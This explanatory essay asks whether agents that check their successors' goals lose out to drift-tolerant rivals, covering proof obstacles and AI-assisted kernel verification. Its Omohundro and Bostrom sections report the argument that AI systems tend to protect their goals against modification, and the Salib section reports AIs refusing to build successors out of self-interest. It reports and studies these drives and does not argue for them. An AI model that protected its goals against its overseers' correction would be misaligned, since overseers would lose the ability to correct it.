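# The competitive cost of preserving goals across successors

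## What is goal preservation, and why might it put an agent at a disadvantage?

Goal preservation is an agent's effort to ensure that whatever takes over its resources and decisions shares its goals. This effort can put the agent at a disadvantage. Suppose that two artificial agents, A and B, hold equal resources, and each has designed a successor more capable than itself. A spends three months testing whether its successor shares its goals before handing over control, while B hands over control on the first day. If each successor can grow its resources by 10% a month, and A's resources don't grow during the tests, B's successor will have 1.33 times as much as A's when A's successor takes over, or 57% of the total. The two then grow at the same rate, so the ratio stays the same unless A's successor designs and tests a successor of its own.

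This arithmetic counts the resources that each line of agents controls, whether or not they still serve the goals of the agent that founded the line. Nobody has checked what B's successor will do with its 57%, and if it wants something that B never wanted, none of that share serves B's goals. A's line can therefore control less than B's and still have far more resources serving its founder's goals.

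A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants as a means. Someone who saves money to travel values the money instrumentally and may value the travel for its own sake. A successor is whatever inherits an agent's resources and decisions, whether a descendant, a newly designed agent, or the agent's own modified future self. A delegate acts on behalf of an agent that still exists. Value drift is a change in final values from one generation or period to the next that the earlier agent did not choose.

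In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives a reason to count an agent's own future self among its successors. Software agents could copy themselves exactly, swap memories, download skills and rebuild their own cognitive architecture. In a population like that, it may make more sense to tell agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or personalities. For such an agent, keeping its goals would be a large part of surviving.

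A goal-preserving agent spends resources, or gives up options, so that its successors and delegates share its final values. A drift-tolerant agent accepts successors whatever their final values. It may do so out of indifference. For example, an agent that cares only about what happens this week has no stake in what its successor wants next year. But an indifferent agent also has no particular reason to build or protect a powerful successor. Another kind of drift-tolerant agent wants its successors to have power whatever they do with it, as a dynast might want the family to rule. This agent will invest heavily in its successors without testing whether they share its other values. It still has a reason to check that each successor wants successors of its own, because otherwise the line would end.

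### Why most goals give a reason to preserve themselves

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless something explicitly counteracted them. One is a tendency to protect the system's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. He explained why in a short talk, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). When a system changes its own software, the change affects everything it does afterwards. A better algorithm therefore improves its performance permanently, but a modification that subtly alters its goals will make it behave badly from then on, as judged by the goals it has now. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, makes it want to burn them. The altered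 agent would use all its skill to work against its original goals.

Omohundro therefore expects such systems to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves, to model themselves in detail, and to work out what their goals are, because designers may have left those goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. This work accounts for a good part of the disadvantage of preserving goals.

Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to work towards its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He restricts the argument to final goals. An intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns, so an agent that preserves its final goals can still change its methods.

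An agent should give up no more to test a successor than the test is worth to it. Let *p* be the probability that an untested successor shares the agent's final values, *G* the value to the agent of a successor that does, and *g* the value of carrying on without one. Assume that a successor with other values is worth nothing to the agent. Handing over without a test is then worth *pG*. With a perfect test, the agent hands over if the successor passes and carries on as before if it fails, which is worth *pG* + (1 − *p*)*g*. If *pG* exceeds *g*, the agent would have handed over without a test, so the test is worth the difference, (1 − *p*)*g*. With *p* at 0.9, *G* at 10 and *g* at 1, the test is worth 0.1, or one hundredth of the value of a good successor. The test is worth more if a successor with other values would do active harm, like the book-burner. If such a successor is worth −*L*, the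 agent should give up at most (1 − *p*)(*g* + *L*). A drift-tolerant agent of the dynastic kind values every capable successor at *G*, so it should give up nothing for the test.

The same reasoning applies to delegates and even to copies. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) discusses systems that spread copies of themselves for safety. Losing any one copy then matters less, but each system will still usually want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of the commitment of others.

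Both Omohundro and Bostrom allow exceptions. Bostrom has four:

- Social signalling. If possible partners cannot trust an agent to keep its side of a bargain, it may adopt the honouring of its commitments as a final goal, and let them verify that it has done so.
- Social preferences. Others may care what the agent's goals are, and the agent may have reason to satisfy or to frustrate them.
- Preferences about its own goals, such as a final goal of becoming compassionate.
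- Storage costs. If part of a utility function is expensive to keep and unlikely ever to make a difference, the agent may delete it.

Omohundro also mentions the resources needed to store a utility function, and a contrived utility function that is best satisfied by overwriting itself. His most interesting case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is an agent that makes itself want revenge, even to its own detriment, and reveals this to deter anyone who might harm it.

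The agent chooses these changes, usually because its old goals recommend them, so they are not value drift as defined above. But its goals still change. An agent that made itself hate giving in to blackmail would keep refusing long after refusal had stopped serving its original goals.

Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their final values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. People also sometimes change their values knowingly. For example, someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to value the child for its own sake, even though they do not yet do so and may not even like children much.

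*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, separates the claim that a generic AI design could end up with these drives from the claim that it very likely would. It finds strong support in the paper for the weaker claim but holds that the stronger one needs further assumptions. That seems right for goal preservation in particular. The argument applies to agents that have goals about the future, can foresee how a modification would affect those goals, and act on what they foresee. It shows that such agents have a reason to preserve their goals, but not how much doing so would disadvantage them against rivals.

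### The strategy-stealing assumption

One baseline for comparing rivals is to assume that an agent's values make no difference to how much it can gain. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a version of this in 2019, called the strategy-stealing assumption. It is the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would capture a similar amount of flexible influence. An unaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people around it. Flexible influence is useful for many different goals, as land, minerals and computers are, so its holder can gather it now and decide later how to use it.

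The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from game theory. In many symmetric two-player games, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make an arbitrary opening move and then follow the same winning strategy. Christiano uses the idea more loosely. Suppose that people control 99% of all resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people can divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group can do whatever the AI does. All hundred parties then do equally well in expectation, so the people end up with 99% of the influence.

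The mathematics behind this is in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players picks an action and receives a nonnegative share of a total of 1. The shares depend on the players' actions and possibly on an unknown fact about the environment. The game is symmetric if permuting the players along with their actions permutes their shares in the same way, so that no player has an advantage from their position. Taylor proves that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for a whole number *k* above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total in expectation, whatever the unknown fact is, provided it knows the other players' policies.

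In the proof, the large coalition splits into *k* − 1 groups, each as big as the opposition, with any leftover players acting arbitrarily. Each group independently chooses its actions from the same probability distribution as the opposition. By symmetry, each group has the same expected payoff as the opposition. These *k* equal payoffs cannot add up to more than 1, so the opposition's expected payoff is at most 1/*k*. Setting *k* to 100 gives the 99% in Christiano's example.

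The theorem does not guarantee every majority a proportional share, because the leftover players can be a liability. According to a comment under Taylor's post, coalitions of nearly two thirds of the players can get no more than half the total in some games. For example, in a game with five players, each chooses red or blue, everyone in the larger group pays one dollar, and the smaller group divides the money. A team of two picks one of each colour. The other three do best by splitting two and one, but they still lose 50 cents between them. If the players' results are rescaled to make the game unit-sum, these three fifths of the players hold exactly half of the total.

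Taylor points out that copying a rival is also difficult in practice, because what an agent should do to gain resources depends on where it is and what it already has. The agent would have to work out from the rival's behaviour a general way of turning circumstances into resources, and she leaves open how to do that. The unit-sum condition also excludes threats to destroy part of the total, which real competitors can make.

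Christiano regards the assumption as a good approximation and lists eleven ways it might fail. Several arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others. AI systems and institutions are easier to build for a goal when it is easy to check whether the goal has been achieved, and simple goals are easier to coordinate around. The extreme case may be the "locust-like" values that Joe Carlsmith describes in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, which are only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

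Christiano names value drift over generations, also on the list, as the most obvious way the assumption has failed historically. People have never been able to leave their influence to exact copies of themselves, and parents cannot set a child's final values. The fidelity of human values, meaning the probability that a copy matches its original in the respect at issue, has therefore been low, and each generation's influence has passed to people who wanted partly different things. A group that copied a rival's every move could match its wealth for a lifetime and then lose that wealth to other purposes, while a rival with faithful successors kept to its aim. The disadvantage in that history comes from low fidelity, whereas the competitive worry about goal preservation concerns what an agent must give up to raise fidelity.

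That disadvantage also makes the game between A and B asymmetric. A can copy B by handing over on the first day, and A's successor will then gather as much as B's does. But A counts those resources as its own influence only if the successor shares its values, whereas B, if it is drift-tolerant in the dynastic sense, counts them either way. The same action therefore gives A and B different shares by their own standards, which cannot happen in a symmetric game.

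Avoiding the gamble puts A at a disadvantage in three ways. B has none of these disadvantages, which is the starting point of the argument that drift-tolerant agents would win a long competition. Verification takes time and resources, and it may exclude good designs whose values A can't inspect. A is also slower, because its successor stands idle while the checks run and rivals take ground it could have had. Finally, A adapts less well when it rejects a change that would make its successor more capable, or better suited to new conditions, because the change would also alter what the successor wants.

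## What is the argument that agents indifferent to successor values would win?

According to this argument, goal-preserving agents use some of their resources to check their successors' values, while indifferent agents can put those resources into growth. Over a long competition, the indifferent agents would therefore end up with most of the resources. An early version of the argument appeared in 2013 as an objection to the more hopeful view that competition among far-sighted agents does not favour any particular values.

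### Why selection might favour patience

*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano 2013), written six years before Christiano wrote about strategy-stealing, argues that any agent that cares about the future has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself, whatever it wants the resources for. Christiano therefore disagrees with the many people who expect competition to wear away empathy until only self-interest and skilful manipulation remain. Suppose that one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first agent will also expand, or join with others to stop its rival, so that it has resources to spend on happy people later. If both expand equally well, selection does not favour either one's values.

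History doesn't look like this, and Christiano gives two reasons. Animals follow short-range drives rather than working backwards from a distant outcome, so the ones that spread were those whose drives happened to make them multiply and take resources. Similarly, he thinks organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values.

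The other reason is value drift. People's descendants are only "very lossy copies" of them, so even someone who plans well for the distant future can't reliably pass that tendency on, and selection can act only on traits that are reliably inherited. Charitable foundations have the same problem. As they grow, the new staff shape what they do, and their values slowly move back towards those of the people available to hire.

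Machine intelligence could change both conditions. If each generation could directly set the values of the next, the agents that cared most about the future would have the most influence over it. Christiano concludes that selection would then favour patience. Patient investors save more and end up richer, people who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and people who care about the government of the next century will work to shape it instead of trying to win today. If two investors start with equal capital, and the patient one's wealth grows by 4% a year while the other spends more and grows by 2%, the patient investor has seven times as much after 100 years.

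Christiano went on to argue that the future will probably be good, because most people's preferences about the distant future are fairly decent. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, splits this argument into three premises and disputes each, partly with a model of how groups grow and shrink. Religious and political fanatics also care intensely about the distant future, so selection for patience could favour them as much as anyone. Their movements can spread quickly in frightening times, because they offer a simple, emotionally compelling ideology and a strong sense of belonging. If so, patient people's values affect how fast their numbers grow, and selection acts on more than patience. Crawford claims only that nobody should be confident that fanatics won't win.

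### The objection that value-stable agents may be too inefficient

In the comments on *Why might the future be good?*, a reader listed three assumptions that Christiano had not stated:

- People will build far-sighted agents with stable values soon, before much more evolution has taken place.
- They will succeed in giving those agents the altruistic values that people still have at that point.
- Those agents will outcompete rivals that are short-sighted and subject to value drift, or at least survive alongside them.

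Christiano agreed that he had not dealt with the transition to machine intelligence, during which values could change in important ways. He thought people would probably handle it, with a chance above 50% but below 90%, mainly because everyone wants the same outcome and no obstacle yet looks insurmountable. He thought he had already answered the worry about survival. In his view, a competitor that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else.

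The reader then clarified that the kind of value-stable agent humans can build in the time available "may be too inefficient to survive under competitive pressure" from other designs of mind or organisation, though it might still survive as a singleton, a sole ruler with no rivals. The reader also doubted that everyone wants the same outcome, since many AI researchers seemed to prefer designs that accumulate useful heuristics and have no clear goal to keep stable. The thread contains no later reply from Christiano.

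His earlier reply doesn't answer this version of the objection, because an agent that tolerates drift isn't necessarily short-sighted. The dynast described earlier, who wants the family to rule no matter what it does with its power, can plan for centuries. Selection for patience would remove agents that don't care about the future at all, but it would leave dynasts. The example can be extended with two more investors, both as patient as the one whose wealth grows by 4% a year. One is a dynast and also grows by 4%. The other gives up half a percentage point a year to make sure that its heirs share its aims, and grows by 3.5%. After 100 years the goal-preserving investor has more than four times as much as the impatient one, but only 62% of what the dynast has.

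The objection is also about timing. Even if an efficient, value-stable agent is possible, people may not know how to build one when the competition begins, and later progress would not help an agent that had already lost.

### Why copying a rival is not enough

The fuller version of the argument starts from the claim that some values help an agent compete. For example, agents that enjoy hard work may gain more resources than agents that live for pleasure. A sophisticated pleasure-seeker could respond by working just as hard for now and using the resources it gains for pleasure later. This is the strategy-stealing assumption applied to a single agent. But the plan works only if whoever holds the resources later still wants to use them for pleasure. An agent that has worked for a thousand years, and redesigned itself many times to work better, may have come to want only to work. To prevent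 this, the pleasure-seeker has to control how it changes, which an agent that values work for its own sake has less need to do.

Any plan to gather resources now and use them later therefore depends on preserving the goal in between, and the longer the plan, the more changes the goal has to survive. The argument requires only that some agents have to give up more than others to preserve their goals, not that preserving them is impossible.

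Carlsmith makes the same point in passing in his 2025 talk, where he lists ways that strategy-stealing could fail. One is that some agents might not care what their future minds or children value, and so save the effort of preventing drift. He does not estimate how much effort this saves, and he worries more about locust-like values. He also suggests that less reflective or less cautious agents may have an advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own lights. This widens the argument, because an agent that cares about its successors' values but forgets to check them saves as much effort as a dynast does. It would have the same competitive advantage, at least until the successor did something that weakened the line.

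A mind's values can also change without a redesign. Some people give money away while they are young because they fear that they will later lose the desire to give. Some deeply religious people avoid learning things that might weaken their faith. Both groups give up wealth or knowledge that could have made them more influential. If savings grow by 5% a year, someone who gives away $1,000 today gives up the chance to give about $4,300 in 30 years. If the cause needs the money equally at either time, waiting is better for the cause only if the chance that the person will still want to give is above 23%. Someone who doesn't mind losing the desire to give has no such reason to give early.

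Copying raises the same problem. An agent that isn't sure its copies will keep its goals, and has no reliable way to coordinate with them, has reason to make few, while an agent that doesn't mind what they do can make as many as its resources allow. Proponents compare this with countries whose colonies or mercenaries eventually turned against them. Some of those colonies became extremely powerful and, in a sense, extended the influence of the countries that founded them. But this counts as success only if the founding country regards the power of an independent former colony as its own. The comparison is also weak evidence about selection, because it includes only colonies that flourished and leaves out countries that gained nothing from founding colonies or lost wars to them.

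The process can even happen inside a single agent. When bold moves succeed, the habits and impulses behind them grow stronger, and a person who first took risks to achieve some aim may come to take them for their own sake. To prevent this, the agent would have to restrain some of its most useful habits.

### Could a fixed goal component remove the cost?

One proposal for avoiding the competitive disadvantage of preserving goals is to give the agent separate components for its utility function, world model and planning methods. The agent could then upgrade the world model and planner repeatedly while copying the utility function unchanged. If this worked, checking a successor's goals would take little more than comparing two files, and the dynast's advantage would almost disappear.

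Proponents of the argument reply that capable AI systems are not built this way. A neural network acquires its abilities and any goals through training, and both are spread through the same numerical weights. Suppose a network trained only to predict its data has come to want paperclips, and now wants to design a more efficient version of itself for specialised hardware. It may understand no better than a human researcher how its weights produce this desire, in which case it doesn't know what to copy.

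Even if an agent had a separate component for its goals, that might not be enough to preserve them. A component labeled "utility function" may not control what the system does, because training can produce goals elsewhere in the system. What the component means also depends on the rest of the system. Suppose that a utility function counts books, but a successor's better model of the world represents only particles and forces. Someone would have to work out which arrangements of particles are books, and a mistake would change the goal even if the function's code stayed the same. A modular design therefore doesn't automatically preserve goals, but preserving them might not always take a lot of resources, since an agent might find a reliable method and reuse it.

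Another reply to the argument draws on coherence theorems. These show that, under certain assumptions, an agent whose choices don't maximise the expected value of any utility function will accept a series of trades that is sure to leave it worse off. Competition should therefore favour agents that do maximise a utility function, and such agents usually have reason to protect it, as Omohundro argued. But a dynast can have a coherent utility function that assigns higher value to futures where its successors are numerous and powerful. Accepting a wide range of successors would not by itself let a rival exploit it through bad trades. The theorems rule out some ways of choosing, but they don't show that all coherent goals are equally easy to pursue.

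The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, does not show that an agent can find a successor that would pursue its goal as effectively as any rival. Even if such a mind is possible for every goal, the agent still has to find one and recognise it.

### The argument as numbered premises

The argument can now take a form in which each step is open to challenge:

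1. An agent has to give up resources, time or useful designs to make sure that its successors share its final values.
2. A drift-tolerant agent that wants powerful successors avoids most of this cost, and is otherwise as capable and patient as a goal-preserving one.
3. The cost keeps returning as agents become more capable, and does not shrink to almost nothing.
4. Goal preservation brings no competitive benefit large enough to offset the cost.
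5. Competition continues for long enough for the difference to accumulate.
6. The successors of drift-tolerant agents are always drift-tolerant too.

If all six hold, drift-tolerant lines grow faster than goal-preserving ones in every generation, and their share of the total approaches 100%.

Drift-tolerant agents avoid most of the cost of preserving goals almost by definition. Assuming that they otherwise match their rivals isolates the effect of drift tolerance, though real agents would differ in other ways. The remaining premises are empirical, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

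The disadvantage of preserving goals could be temporary. Some critics expect the first superintelligent designers to solve the problem of checking successors more or less permanently, after which further checks would take almost no effort. Proponents answer that each successor is also harder to understand than the last. If the critics are right, goal-preserving agents would start behind and keep a smaller share than they might have had, but their share would stop falling.

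Preserving goals across successors could also bring offsetting benefits. Agents that share a goal can pass discoveries to one another without bargaining, whereas members of a lineage that tolerates drift may want different things and fight over them. The argument works only if such benefits are smaller than the burden of checking successors' values, and its logic does not establish that they are.

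Competition might also end, either because a single agent takes control or because rivals agree to restrain it. The reader who objected to Christiano acknowledged the first possibility, since a sole ruler can be inefficient without losing to a rival. Proponents reply that a ruler's own departments and sub-agents could still compete for influence, and that a ruler who suppressed all such competition might stagnate.

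The inheritance of drift tolerance is easier to overlook, and even rare exceptions can change the outcome. An agent that accepts successors whatever they value will sometimes accept one that insists on preserving its own goals. That successor will check the agents it creates, so its line is unlikely to become drift-tolerant again. Suppose that goal-preserving lines lose 2% of their resources to checking each generation and never change back, while 1% of the resources of drift-tolerant lines pass each generation to successors that turn out to be goal-preserving. If the lines are otherwise alike, the goal-preserving share settles at half of all resources. In general, that share settles at the rate of conversion divided by the rate of loss to checking. If the conversion rate equals or exceeds the loss rate, goal-preserving agents end up with nearly everything.

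A dynast could prevent these conversions by testing whether each successor is drift-tolerant. It would then have to verify its successors too, and would be preserving at least one of its values. The test might still take much less work than establishing that a successor shares a long list of human values, in which case the dynast would keep most of its advantage.

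## Can an agent prove that a more capable successor shares its goals?

The safest handover would come with a mathematical proof that the successor will pursue the agent's goals. Tests cover only the situations the tester tries, and small risks add up over a long line of successors. If each handover has a 99.9% chance of preserving the goals, they have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 handovers. A correct proof would cover every situation its assumptions allow. But an agent can't always prove this even about a mind that reasons exactly as it does, and when a proof is possible, it takes a lot of work.

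### Trusting a successor whose actions are unpredictable

An agent can't check a more capable successor by predicting what the successor will do in every situation. If the agent could do that, it could choose equally good actions itself and would gain little from the successor except speed. Someone who writes a chess program stronger than herself can't predict its moves, or she would play as well as it does. She can still be confident that it will beat her because of what she knows about how it chooses moves.

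Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named reasoning about a more capable successor "Vingean reflection" in 2015, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains that standard Bayesian decision theory doesn't help much because it assumes logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent already knows every consequence of what it knows, so knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing exactly which policy it will follow. A real agent has to plan to some level of detail and trust its future self with the rest.

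### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed how this trust can fail even when an agent and its successor reason in the same way. Suppose that an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, where "safe" is shorthand for serving the agent's goals. It does its proofs in a formal theory *T*, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It now wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory, but finds proofs much faster. To approve the successor, the agent must prove in *T* that everything the successor does will be safe. It might reason as follows:

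1. The successor will take an action only if it has found a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
2. So for any action that the successor takes, *T* proves that the action is safe.
3. So the action is safe.

The last step assumes that whatever *T* proves is true. The agent has to prove in *T* that this step is valid, but a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 prevents this, even though the agent already relies on *T* for all its own decisions. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*" for some statement *S*, then *T* also proves *S*. A theory that could prove this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including "0 = 1" and "burning the library is safe", and would be useless for choosing actions.

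The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *L* be the sentence "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*", and suppose that *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*". If *T* proves *L*, then *T* also proves that it proves *L*, and so it proves *S*. This argument can be formalized in *T*, so *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *S*". Combined with the supposition, this gives "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*", which is *L*. *T* therefore proves *L* and, by the earlier argument, *S*.

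The argument needs only a few principles about proof, such as that a theory which proves something can also prove that it does. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same principles in the standard logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents. These logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences that refer to themselves. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem while keeping a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

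An agent can still trust a weaker theory than its own. Let *T*₁ be *T* plus the axiom that everything *T* proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₁ can approve a successor that uses *T*. But that successor can't approve another that uses *T*, so its own successor has to use a still weaker theory. An agent that wants to leave room for 100 successors could start with 100 of these axioms, each stating that everything the theory below it proves is true. Every handover would use up one axiom, so each successor could prove less than the last, even though it is supposed to be more capable.

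Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed theories that avoid this countdown, but *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls such constructions clever and somewhat unnatural. It explains that delegating is harder than acting because an agent can accept its own proofs one at a time, but to delegate it must affirm in advance every judgement the other agent might make. One solution is to limit the successor to proving theorems, while the original agent checks each proof and takes the action itself. An agent that modifies its own code could similarly put some parts off limits. These restrictions avoid the obstacle but give up much of the benefit of a better successor. If the original agent has to approve every action, it can act only as fast as it can check proofs, while a rival's successor acts directly.

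### Probabilities and shorter proofs

Another way around the obstacle is to give up certainty. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied an approach called probabilistic reflection, which uses theories that assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about those same probabilities. They proved that there is a coherent assignment in which, whenever the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the claim that it lies between them has probability 1. An agent with such beliefs could know its own probabilities as precisely as it liked, though never exactly, and this small imprecision prevents the contradictions. The proof does not provide a way to compute such an assignment.

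Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, provides an algorithm that sets prices for bets on mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Over time, the algorithm learns to trust its future beliefs. Conditional on later giving a statement a probability above 80%, it now gives that statement a probability of roughly 80% or more. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, so an agent can't tell whether it has waited long enough to trust a particular successor. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice, and it deals with beliefs rather than a successor's actions.

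In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study actions and ask when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent keeps them over time. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents that reason probabilistically, though he didn't show that such agents would tile. They sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its circumstances. These results are progress, because according to *Embedded Agency* those available in 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any outcome above a threshold.

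Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle. In 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length. He also used it to show that if two programs each cooperate when they find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, both will find one and cooperate. But this establishes trust about only one choice in a known game, and an agent needs to trust its successor about choices that nobody has thought of yet.

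All this work assumes that somebody has already written down what the successor should do. An agent that builds a new agent, instead of relying on its future self, also has to get its values into the new agent. *Embedded Agency* treats this as a separate problem.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as evidence that nobody can verify an AI system's goals. To see how the theorem works, suppose an agent has a checker that can tell whether any given program will ever burn a book. For any program *P* that burns no books, the agent could write a new program that runs *P* and then burns a book if *P* finishes. The checker's answer for the new program would reveal whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can settle this for every program, so the checker can't exist. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result to every property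 of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none has.

The theorem applies to checkers that must give a correct yes or no for every program. It does not apply to a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and it does not rule out proving that a particular program never burns books. A designer can therefore avoid having to judge arbitrary programs by building only those whose behaviour it knows how to prove.

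An agent that builds only successors it can prove share its goals gives up all other designs, including any that would grow faster. Suppose that agent A follows this rule and its best provable successor grows its resources by 8% a month, while agent B considers every design and finds a successor that grows its resources by 10% a month. If the two successors start with equal resources, B's will have twice as much as A's after 38 months, even if A's proof took no time.

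### How much work did it take to verify seL4?

The best figures for how much work a proof takes come from operating-system kernels. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so an error in it can compromise everything else. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof that the code always follows its specification.

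Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, or nine times as much work. About 9 of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team that had done this before would need 2 person-years to build a similar kernel and 6 for its proof, which is still three times as much work.

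Changing the kernel also meant changing the proof, which took more work when the change affected more of the system. One new system call took a day to design and write, and its proof took less than a week of one person's time. Adding another feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke many assumptions elsewhere, and proving the kernel correct again took about one person-year, or 17% of the original effort. An agent that redesigns itself thoroughly would make changes of this second kind more often.

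The team also made the kernel easier to verify by running it on one processor core with interrupts mostly disabled, because proofs about concurrent events are much harder. These restrictions slowed it down surprisingly little. Sending a message between programs took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel that used hand-written assembly for that task, although the code that achieved 224 cycles was not yet verified. In the 1970s, the developers of UCLA Secure Unix had simplified their kernel so much for verification that it ran about ten times slower. The performance loss required for a proof therefore depends on the available methods, and it has shrunk a great deal.

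### Machine-written proofs

AI systems have since taken over much of the proof-writing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small language model that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27.06%, but on a different selection of theorems. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, combined a language model with conventional proof tools and proved 77.6% of another set of seL4 theorems. Experts working with the system did 71.1% less proof-writing on average. If the same reduction applied to all 11 person-years of the seL4 proof, about 3.2 would remain. Specialised systems may not be necessary, since *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) got better results from general coding agents such as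 Claude Code and Codex.

The largest reduction in proof effort so far is in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), in which Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days and less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rent for several computers. Even if both of them worked every day, that is less than one person-year, compared with 11 for seL4. Nobody had designed xv6 for verification. It runs on several cores and allows interrupts inside the kernel, which seL4 had largely avoided. Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little apart from fixing bugs. For this kernel, at least, proof no longer required giving up the faster or more complicated design.

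When the source code changed, the agents typically needed 35 minutes to update the proof. Most updates only had to account for code that had moved to new addresses, so this is weak evidence about how long a proof would take to update after a thorough redesign. The slowest update took 12.2 hours because a new check in the code had also changed what had to be proved.

But the comparison with seL4 is rough, because the projects proved different things. The xv6 proof establishes that the kernel never does certain wrong things, but not that it will keep making progress or that one program can't learn another's secrets. The researchers also guided the agents closely, with prompts totalling about 160,000 words. They didn't have to read the proofs, which a computer checks, but they had to make sure the final theorem matched what they meant to prove. One of their main theorems, about what appears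 on the screen, depends on more than 4,600 lines of definitions, as well as a long model of the processor. When they compared their hardware model with three real or simulated systems, they found 35 discrepancies, which matter because a valid proof based on a wrong model may not hold for the real machine.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had a similar experience with security software. AI agents wrote and verified it with 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable verification by hand. But the proof tool could not detect some defects, so tests and human review were needed to resolve them. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person and a group of AI agents took a verified system as far as a chip design in five weeks. The paper concludes that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust.

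An agent can't prove that a successor shares its goals without a precise statement of what that means, and nobody has one for an agent whose goals are spread through the weights of a neural network. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, fits on one line, and mathematicians agree about what it means. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reported that Anthropic's AI had written a machine-checkable proof of the theorem in 11 days. Easier proofs can show that a successor's software does not crash or leak data, but assessing its goals still requires audits and oversight experiments.

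### What can an agent do without a proof?

An agent that can't verify that a more capable successor shares its goals may decide not to build one. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason to refuse, because a more capable system with different goals would threaten its predecessor for the same reasons that it would threaten people.

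Salib considers whether an AI could solve the problem by giving its successor the same objective function, the formula that training uses to reward a system. He thinks this would fail, because a system can learn to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training. In one experiment, an AI learned to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, although half were useless. A successor trained on the same objective could likewise acquire goals its predecessor never had.

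The agent could instead make exact digital copies of itself. This would give it more workers without a new design, but Salib points out that the copies could still become rivals. An AI that wants to maximise the amount of metal it personally bends gains nothing when a copy bends some. He expects such self-centred goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. An agent that cares about the total amount of bent metal would not have this problem, though large groups of copies might still behave in ways that none of them intended.

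Faster hardware is another option. Salib considers it fairly safe, but notes that the agent might need to build something as conspicuous as a chip factory, and that thinking much faster could itself change the agent's priorities. Critics reply that running the same program on more processors makes it little harder to preserve goals. If they are right, an agent that refuses to redesign itself could still become much more capable.

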